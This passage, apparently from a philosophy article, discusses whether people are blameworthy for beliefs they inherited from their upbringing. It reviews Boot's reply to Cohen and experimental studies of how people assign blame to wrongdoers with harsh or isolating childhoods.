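In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a reply that borrows Cohen's title, Boot argues that Cohen's third premise is false. Boot says that people who keep a belief after reflection don't realise that their grounds are no better than anyone else's. They keep it because they think their grounds are better. Cohen himself, for example, decided that Quine's arguments were bad, not that they were as good as his own. Boot is probably right about what most believers think. But Cohen's premise also covers people who could easily come to realise that their grounds are no better, and there may be many of them.

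Boot also argues that a rational person doesn't need grounds that are conclusively better than a rival's. The physicists Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein disagreed about the nature of physical reality, and neither could prove the other wrong, but nobody calls them irrational. Boot sees no reason to judge their students differently. There may be a reason, though, because a student who would have followed Einstein at another university has less claim than Bohr did to trust their own judgment of physics.

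Boot also charges that Cohen confuses causes with reasons. "My grandmother told me" gives the cause of the father's belief, and "girls never use their schooling" a reason for it. Boot follows Gerald Gaus in distinguishing what first produced a belief from what sustains it now, and thinks rationality depends mainly on what sustains it. But Cohen accepted that upbringing acts as a cause. He appealed to upbringing only to explain the difference between the twins, because he thought their reasons were equally good and so could not explain that difference.

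Boot then tries to show with an example that Cohen's argument leads to absurd results. Harry and Harold learn at Harvard that the analytic/synthetic distinction is false, and Gerald learns at Oxford that it is sound. After all three think it over, Harold and Gerald keep their views, while Harry comes to agree with Gerald. According to Boot, Cohen must say that Gerald is irrational and Harry is not, although they now believe the same thing after the same sort of reflection. But Cohen doesn't have to call Harry rational. Cohen's first two premises apply to everyone, so Harry too needs a justified belief that his grounds are better than Harold's. Cohen also wrote that many other differences of belief have no more rational basis than inherited ones.

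Boot thinks a believer is entitled to favour her own view because it has survived her reflection, whereas she can't know that she would have kept the rival view if she had grown up with it. But he also accepts that upbringing shapes how people reflect and what they count as evidence, which weakens this argument. He ends by conceding that it may be irrational to be *certain* of an inherited belief when equally capable people who grew up without it disagree. If he is right, the informed father may keep his belief but shouldn't be certain of it, which gives him more reason to ask questions before he takes his daughter out of school.

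### From irrational to blameworthy

Even if Cohen's argument is sound, it shows only that certain beliefs are irrational, and irrational people are not always to blame. A woman may know that flying is safer than driving and still believe, as her plane takes off, that it will crash. Her belief is irrational, but she deserves sympathy rather than blame. If Cohen was irrational about the analytic/synthetic distinction, no one seems to have grounds for complaint.

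To blame the informed father, we need to add something about what is at stake for other people, or about a duty of inquiry. The most plausible argument combines the two:

1. The father realises that he would believe the opposite if he had grown up elsewhere, and he cannot justifiably say that his grounds are better.
2. He therefore has reason to think that he may well be mistaken.
3. If he is mistaken and acts on his belief, he will seriously harm his daughter.
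4. People who have reason to think they may be about to harm someone in this way ought to check first, if they can.
5. He could check, but he doesn't.
6. So he is to blame, unless he has some other excuse.

Cohen's argument supports at most the first two steps. The fourth step is a moral claim, and someone could accept it while thinking Cohen is wrong about rationality, because any good reason to suspect a mistake could replace the first step.

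This is a duty to act rather than to believe, like the obligations Peels describes. Cormick likewise sees no use in telling either twin to give up her faith, since neither twin can do so at will. But we can criticise people for what they do about their beliefs, such as refusing to listen to opponents or continuing to defend a claim in public as if they didn't know how weak its support was. The father can walk to the next town and ask, or keep paying the fees until he has asked.

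Cormick also allows that it can be reasonable to keep a conviction because giving it up would mean losing too much, although this doesn't make the conviction any more likely to be true. One of the twins might stay in her Church because she would otherwise lose most of her friends. The father has a worse excuse, because his daughter will lose her education if he keeps his belief to avoid a possible loss of standing in the village.

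Rosen would ask whether the father realised he ought to check his belief. If he did, and put it off because he was busy with the harvest, he knowingly neglected his duty and Rosen could blame him. But a man can see where his belief came from without concluding that he ought to check it, since he may just think he was lucky to have such a sensible grandmother.

The argument doesn't apply to the unquestioning father if it has never crossed his mind that he would think differently had he grown up elsewhere. This seems to let his lack of curiosity excuse him, but he may have some other fault, such as caring too little about his daughter. If the thought did cross his mind and he pushed it away, he is more like Clifford's shipowner, who stifled his doubts.

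### Good beliefs that people inherit

Cohen's premises apply to a belief whether or not it is true or decent, and one of his examples was his belief in equality. The neighbour who learned at home that girls need as much schooling as boys would have thought the opposite if he had grown up next door. A woman whose parents taught her that slavery is wrong might have defended slavery if she had grown up among slaveholders. If merely seeing that upbringing explains a belief obliges someone to reconsider it, these two are as obliged to do so as the father is.

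It would be strange to blame the woman for not reopening the question of slavery. Perhaps she is like the person who knows that the earth is round. Slaveholders made money from their opinion and seldom consulted the people they owned, so she has a reason to distrust them that doesn't depend on her own view of slavery. But she may never have thought about this. If she simply believed her parents, she is right but can't say why her grounds are better.

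The stakes also differ. If the neighbour is wrong about girls, he will waste some school fees, but if the father is wrong, his daughter will lose her education. The father therefore has a stronger duty to check his belief, but only because its content determines what will happen if he is mistaken. The belief with the higher stakes isn't always the less admirable one. Suppose a woman from a pacifist family becomes minister of defence. Her belief may be noble and true, but if it is false, many people could die, so she has at least as much reason as the father to examine what her parents taught her.

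The teacher also has to consider that if she had grown up in the village, she might have taken her own daughter out of school. *The Origin of Belief*, an essay published by the London School of Economics, describes a modest lesson from such facts: even someone who still thinks his reasons are good should be humble about judging others for their mistakes. The teacher might therefore be slower to condemn the father, without becoming any less sure that he is wrong about girls.

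## How do people assign blame in experiments?

Philosophers on every side of this dispute appeal to what most people would say about slaveholders, selfish parents and dictators' sons, and a few philosophers and psychologists have run experiments to find out. They usually give each participant a short story about a wrongdoer, vary the wrongdoer's history from one group to the next, and compare the groups' average blame ratings. Most of the stories describe something the wrongdoer does, so the ratings measure blame for an act that comes from a belief, and only indirectly blame for the belief.

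### The dictator's son

Wolf thought people would naturally judge that JoJo, the dictator's son who shares his father's cruel values, is not responsible for what he does. In 2010 Faraci and Shoemaker tested this on ninety students at Bowling Green State University. Each student read one of three stories about a dictator who has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim and is glad to be that sort of person.

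The first story left out the ruler's childhood. The second gave him JoJo's childhood, in a country entirely cut off from the outside world. The third added that he spent a year in a developed country at twenty-one. He learned there that other leaders treat their subjects with respect, but he went home and ruled as his father had.

The students rated how blameworthy he was for these actions, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The dictator with no stated childhood averaged 5.8 and the isolated son 4.77. This gap is larger than chance would easily explain, at roughly 0.7 standard deviations (the usual measure of how far individual ratings spread around their average). The childhood lowered blame by about a point, but no student thought the isolated son entirely blameless, so Wolf's prediction was wrong, at least about these students.

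The son who had lived abroad averaged 4.93, barely more than the son who hadn't. This surprised Faraci and Shoemaker, who had expected people to blame him more once he knew of an alternative. They suggested that his ignorance might be too basic for a year abroad to correct. Most morally ignorant people know that showing ill will is wrong but don't see that a particular act shows it, whereas JoJo doesn't know that showing ill will is wrong. Or perhaps the students thought that even the isolated son had had plenty of chances to learn better, so the year abroad added little.

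The difference between these two sons resembles the difference between the unquestioning father and the informed father, and it would be interesting if people really ignored it. But Faraci and Shoemaker warned that their sample might be too small to tell. With thirty students per story, living abroad could still raise blame by as much as 0.9 points, on a rough calculation from their figures. That is nearly as much as the childhood lowered it. The son who lived abroad also only saw how other leaders behaved. Nobody argued with him, and the story doesn't include what he thought of their behavior.

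### Two men called Tom

*Huck vs. JoJo* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2014) used a more ordinary wrongdoer, Tom, a white man who looks down on everyone who isn't white and thinks it is his moral duty to humiliate them. At twenty-five he moves to a new town, sees a black man who has fallen over, and spits on him.

In one version, Tom grew up in New Orleans, where he learned to respect all people equally, but as an adult he "decided to become a proud racist". In the other, he grew up on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous, where he learned racism as a child, and he fully embraced it as an adult. Eighty-four people read each version and rated how blameworthy Tom was for spitting on a man. The average rating was 6.68 out of 7 for the Tom from New Orleans and 5.4 for the Tom from the island. The gap is about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

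Both Toms believe the same thing and act on it in the same way, so their ratings should have been equal if people cared only about what a belief says. If people thought that such an upbringing fully excuses someone, the islander should have scored close to 1. His average was 5.4, but his ratings varied much more than the other Tom's, so some participants may have excused him a good deal and others hardly at all.

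The experiment keeps the belief's content fixed but changes several things at once about how Tom came to hold it. The Tom from New Orleans didn't inherit his racism, and he also knew the better view and gave it up. The word "decided" makes his racism sound chosen, though people rarely choose their beliefs. The islander embraced his racism as an adult, so it isn't clearly a default belief. Faraci and Shoemaker deliberately left open whether either man had weighed the arguments, followed a hunch or just seen a film. Participants evidently cared about Tom's history, but they may have been responding to where his belief came from, to what else he had learned, or to the suggestion that he chose it.

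### Praise for doing right after a bad upbringing

In another version of the story, Faraci and Shoemaker kept the same two upbringings but had Tom do something good. He is still a racist and would usually spit on the man, but this time he goes against his moral beliefs and helps him up. He resembles Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim while thinking it wrong. Eighty-five people read that Tom was from New Orleans, and eighty-three read that he was from the island. Both groups rated how praiseworthy he was on a similar scale.

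The islander got more praise, by about 0.65 standard deviations. If a bad upbringing simply made people less responsible for what they do, it should have reduced praise as well as blame. In *Good Selves, True Selves*, Faraci and Shoemaker later tested all four stories again with 307 people online. The difference in blame was about the same, but the difference in praise was about half as large.

| Tom's upbringing and what he did | Rating | First study | Online study |
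|---|---|---|---|
| Learned respect, spat on the man | Blame | 6.68 | 6.6 |
| Learned racism, spat on the man | Blame | 5.40 | 5.5 |
| Learned respect, helped the man | Praise | 4.28 | 4.3 |
| Learned racism, helped the man | Praise | 5.40 | 4.9 |

Faraci and Shoemaker first explained both differences by saying that it is harder for the islander to see what he ought to do, so people blame him less for missing it and admire him more when he acts rightly anyway. They compare him with someone who has heard since childhood that a drawing shows a duck, although it can also look like a rabbit. Nobody would be surprised if that person couldn't see the rabbit, and people would be impressed if he saw it quickly.

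This fits Benson's view that blame should depend on how hard it was for someone to see the truth. But the ratings don't test it directly, because participants in the first study rated only blame or praise, not how hard they thought it was for Tom to see the truth.

The online study also asked whether the act expressed Tom's "true self", the person he really is deep down. Participants thought that spitting on the man expressed Tom's true self less if he had been raised on the island, but his upbringing didn't have this effect when he helped. These answers statistically accounted for part of the pattern in the ratings of blame and praise, but that doesn't show that they caused it. Participants who had already decided to blame Tom less might then have said that spitting wasn't really like him.

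The result still gives some reason to doubt that ordinary people agree with Frankfurt that a man's history doesn't matter if he is wholehearted. Both Toms embrace their racism, yet participants treated the inherited racism as less Tom's own. Wolf and others explain reduced blame by a reduced ability to tell right from wrong. Daigle and Demaree-Cotton note in *Blame Mitigation* that findings like this one have led some philosophers to favour explanations based on the deep self instead.

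Faraci and Shoemaker suspect that people give a wrongdoer the benefit of the doubt whenever a story traces his behaviour to something outside him, such as a bad childhood. This is easy when he is a stranger in a questionnaire. They suggest that the gap in blame between the two Toms might disappear if participants had to imagine being the man on the ground and say how angry they would be. Likewise, the unquestioning father's daughter might be less willing than a neighbour to make allowances for him.

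A reviewer pointed out that the experiments lack a natural comparison case in which Tom grows up racist, comes to believe in equality, and helps the man for that reason. Without this case, we can't tell how much of people's harshness towards the Tom from New Orleans comes from his knowingly rejecting his upbringing.

### Explaining a bad character

Many earlier studies had found that people give little or no weight to an offender's unhappy childhood. The psychologists Michael Gill and Stephanie Cerce thought this was because participants mostly learned that the offender had suffered, but not how his past had made him what he was. In 2017 they published six experiments using life stories that did explain this, which they called historicist narratives.

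*What do other people think he deserves?* (Gill and Zungu, 2023) describes an experiment about an office bully called James who deliberately humiliates his subordinates. Some participants also read that James's father had abused him physically and emotionally, which led him to believe that bullying is "the way of the world". They then rated how angry they felt, how much James must have suffered, whether he could choose to stop, and whether he had become a bully of his own free will.

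The life story reduced blame, apparently because it made participants less inclined to think that James had made himself into a bully. They still thought just as firmly that he could stop bullying people. According to *Those who ignore the past are doomed…to be heartless*, such stories don't improve people's view of the wrongdoer's intentions or character either. Pity didn't explain the reduction, since ratings of James's suffering were unrelated to ratings of blame. Blame also fell in another version, described in Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, in which James's parents had spoiled him.

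Gill and Cerce also asked participants what they wanted to happen to the wrongdoer. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Gill reports that the life stories removed the wish to make him suffer, for example by humiliating him or destroying his property, but did not reduce the wish to nonviolently press him to improve. If people feel the same way about beliefs, someone who learned about the unquestioning father's childhood might stop wanting him to suffer for his opinion but still want him to change it.

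These participants reasoned a little like Galen Strawson, who argued that nobody is truly responsible because nobody makes themselves. But his argument applies to everyone, whether or not we know their life story. Until a story suggested otherwise, the participants seem to have assumed that James had made himself a bully.

Gill and Zungu repeated part of this with 520 American students in groups of two or three. Each group also included an actor posing as a student. Every group heard how Robert Harris, a real murderer, had killed two teenage boys, and most also heard how his brutal childhood had deformed his character. After ten minutes of discussion, the students privately rated Harris on scales from 1 to 7.

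When the actor stayed neutral, Harris's life story lowered participants' moral outrage by 0.48 standard deviations and raised their compassion by 0.73, compared with groups that heard only about the murders. Their belief that Harris had freely become the person he was fell by 0.42, while their belief that he could have restrained himself hardly changed. Participants were still far from forgiving him, with outrage averaging 5.58 across the whole study.

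In some groups, the actor argued that Harris's childhood made it no wonder he turned out as he did. Students in these groups felt 0.72 standard deviations less outrage than students who never heard the story of his childhood. In other groups, the actor urged everyone to ignore his childhood. These students believed about as strongly as those who never heard the story that Harris had formed his own character, but their outrage was still 0.44 standard deviations lower. If the story reduced outrage only by making people doubt that Harris had formed his own character, these two sets of students should have been about equally outraged. So something else about the story must also have reduced their outrage.

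These results are also hard to compare with the ratings of JoJo and Tom. Gill and his colleagues define blame as a hostile emotion and measure it by asking about outrage and disgust, while Faraci and Shoemaker asked how blameworthy someone is. A person might feel less outraged at Harris after hearing about his childhood and still think he deserves just as much blame.

Gill and Zungu cite a finding by Gill and Thalla that a life story reduces blame less when the offender tells it himself. People expect someone who understands how his past damaged him to understand better than others why his conduct is wrong. The informed father might therefore do himself little good by telling the teacher that he only thinks this way because of his grandmother, since the teacher could reply that someone who knows this ought to know better.

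### Prejudice that a person is unaware of

Other experiments compare a prejudice that someone knows about with one that they don't. In *Do theories of implicit race bias change moral judgments?* (2010), Cameron, Payne and Knobe gave participants different accounts of the biases behind racial discrimination. Participants held a person who discriminated less morally responsible when the bias was unconscious than when it was automatic, meaning that he might know about it but would find it hard to control. Redford and Ratliff reported in 2016 that people were also more lenient towards someone who discriminated while unaware of his prejudice.

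People would not necessarily be easier on the unquestioning father, because never having examined a belief is different from being unaware of it. If asked whether girls need as much schooling as boys, he would say no without hesitation. A person with an unconscious bias might sincerely say yes, and be dismayed to learn how he treats women. The biased person may seem less to blame because he would reject the bias if he knew about it, while the father gives no sign that he would reject his belief.

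The opposite comparison is no better, because a man who knows he has a bias and struggles to control it has noticed a fault in himself, whereas the informed father has looked at his belief and sees nothing wrong with it.

### Blaming people for what they believe

Alam and Gill acknowledge that experimenters have concentrated on blame for actions, even though people blame each other for beliefs all the time. They think the two kinds of blame are less distinct than they seem, because people judge an act by the state of mind behind it. If a man interrupts a woman, we may blame him because we assume he thinks women don't deserve respect. If we then learn that he is deaf in one ear and didn't hear her, we blame him less, although he has done the same thing.

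This suggests that some of the blame for spitting on the fallen man was blame for Tom's racism, but we can't tell how much. A participant could think that Tom can't help having racist opinions but can help spitting on people, and so give a high blame rating without blaming him for his beliefs at all.

Politics offers a more direct test, since partisans often dislike their opponents for their opinions. Alam and Gill (2024), in *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, recruited 703 American Democrats. About half read how Sabrina, a nineteen-year-old Republican from an evangelical Christian home, came to hold her conservative views. They also read that life experiences shape everybody's political views and that later experiences can change those views. The rest read nothing. Everyone then rated how cold they felt towards Republicans, on a scale where 100 was coldest. Those who had read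 about Sabrina averaged 79 and the others 82, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations.

The effect is small and may not come from learning where Sabrina's beliefs came from. Reading about any likeable young Republican might have helped, as might the message that people can change. An earlier experiment by the same researchers addressed part of this problem. Everyone read a harsh message from a political opponent and could write back. Some participants knew only bland facts about her, such as that she came from Denver and disliked cold winters, while others knew how her upbringing had shaped her politics. Those who knew about her upbringing replied less harshly, so the explanation of her beliefs seems to have mattered beyond making her more familiar. But feeling less cold toward someone or replying more politely is different from thinking that she deserves less blame.

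Blame for a belief may also depend on how much control people think the believer has over it. Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin reported in 2020 that people think others have more voluntary control over their beliefs than they themselves do. An onlooker might therefore think that the informed father could simply have changed his mind after the teacher spoke, while feeling that, given the facts, she has no choice about her own opinions.

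People also disagree about whether careless belief is a moral matter. *Moralized Rationality* (2016) found across eight studies that some people, but not others, regard relying on reason and evidence as a moral virtue, as Clifford did. Scores covered the whole range of the scale and remained stable over four months. An average rating of the unquestioning father might therefore combine harsh ratings from people who think everyone has a duty to examine their beliefs with mild ratings from people who feel no such duty.

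### Testing provenance by itself

None of the experiments described here separates a belief's origin from whether its holder has examined it, and none measures blame for the belief alone. An experiment that did both could describe a man who thinks a daughter's future matters less than a son's but has no children and no say in anyone's schooling, so that participants could blame him only for his belief.

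A first experiment could use four versions of a story about a man who holds a particular belief about girls. He either learned it as a boy or picked it up from a stranger at thirty, and he has either never thought about it since or weighed the case against it and kept it. Where he lives and what his neighbours think would stay the same. Participants would rate separately how wrong the belief is, how much he is to blame for holding it, and how little he seems to care about girls. If blame rose only when he seemed to care less, this would suggest that people treat the history of a belief as evidence of how much he cares, as quality-of-will theories do.

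Four more versions could give him a false but harmless belief, such as that people born in spring live longest. If examining that belief made little difference to blame, but examining the one about daughters made a large difference, people would be considering where a belief came from and what it says together. If ratings varied as much as they did for JoJo, the experiment would need about 130 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a point.

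It would also need participants from more than one country, since most of the people in the studies described here were Americans. Alam and Gill cite evidence that people across cultures blame intentional wrongs more than unintentional ones, but this doesn't show that they would all make the same allowance for an upbringing. People in a village where everybody agrees with the unquestioning father might see nothing to excuse.

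### From ordinary judgment to moral conclusions

If a philosopher defends a theory by saying that everyone shares a certain judgment, a survey can refute that defense. Wolf introduced her requirement of sanity partly to account for the judgment that JoJo isn't responsible. Since most people seem not to make that judgment, Faraci and Shoemaker concluded that she had given no good reason for the requirement. She could still defend it by arguing, for instance, that it is unfair to blame people who cannot see what they are doing wrong, and the students' ratings don't refute that argument.

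A survey also cannot show that a popular judgment is correct. If someone had asked the free people of ancient Sumer about the slaveholding lord, nearly all of them would presumably have said he deserved no blame, because they saw nothing wrong with owning slaves. Shoemaker himself allows, in a post on OUPblog, that ordinary people's views on responsibility might be irrelevant to more considered theories of it, though he thinks theorists have to deal with the results somehow.

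Some experiments give reason to distrust the judgments they record. Gill and Zungu describe one in which participants argued as Harris's prosecutors or defenders and then gave their own opinions. Among those who had heard about his childhood, former defenders blamed him less than former prosecutors did, although both groups knew the same facts. In another, Gill and Pizzuto studied White participants who blamed Black people for racial inequalities in areas such as education and crime. These participants made allowances for a violent White offender because of his upbringing, but ignored the same life story when the offender was Black.
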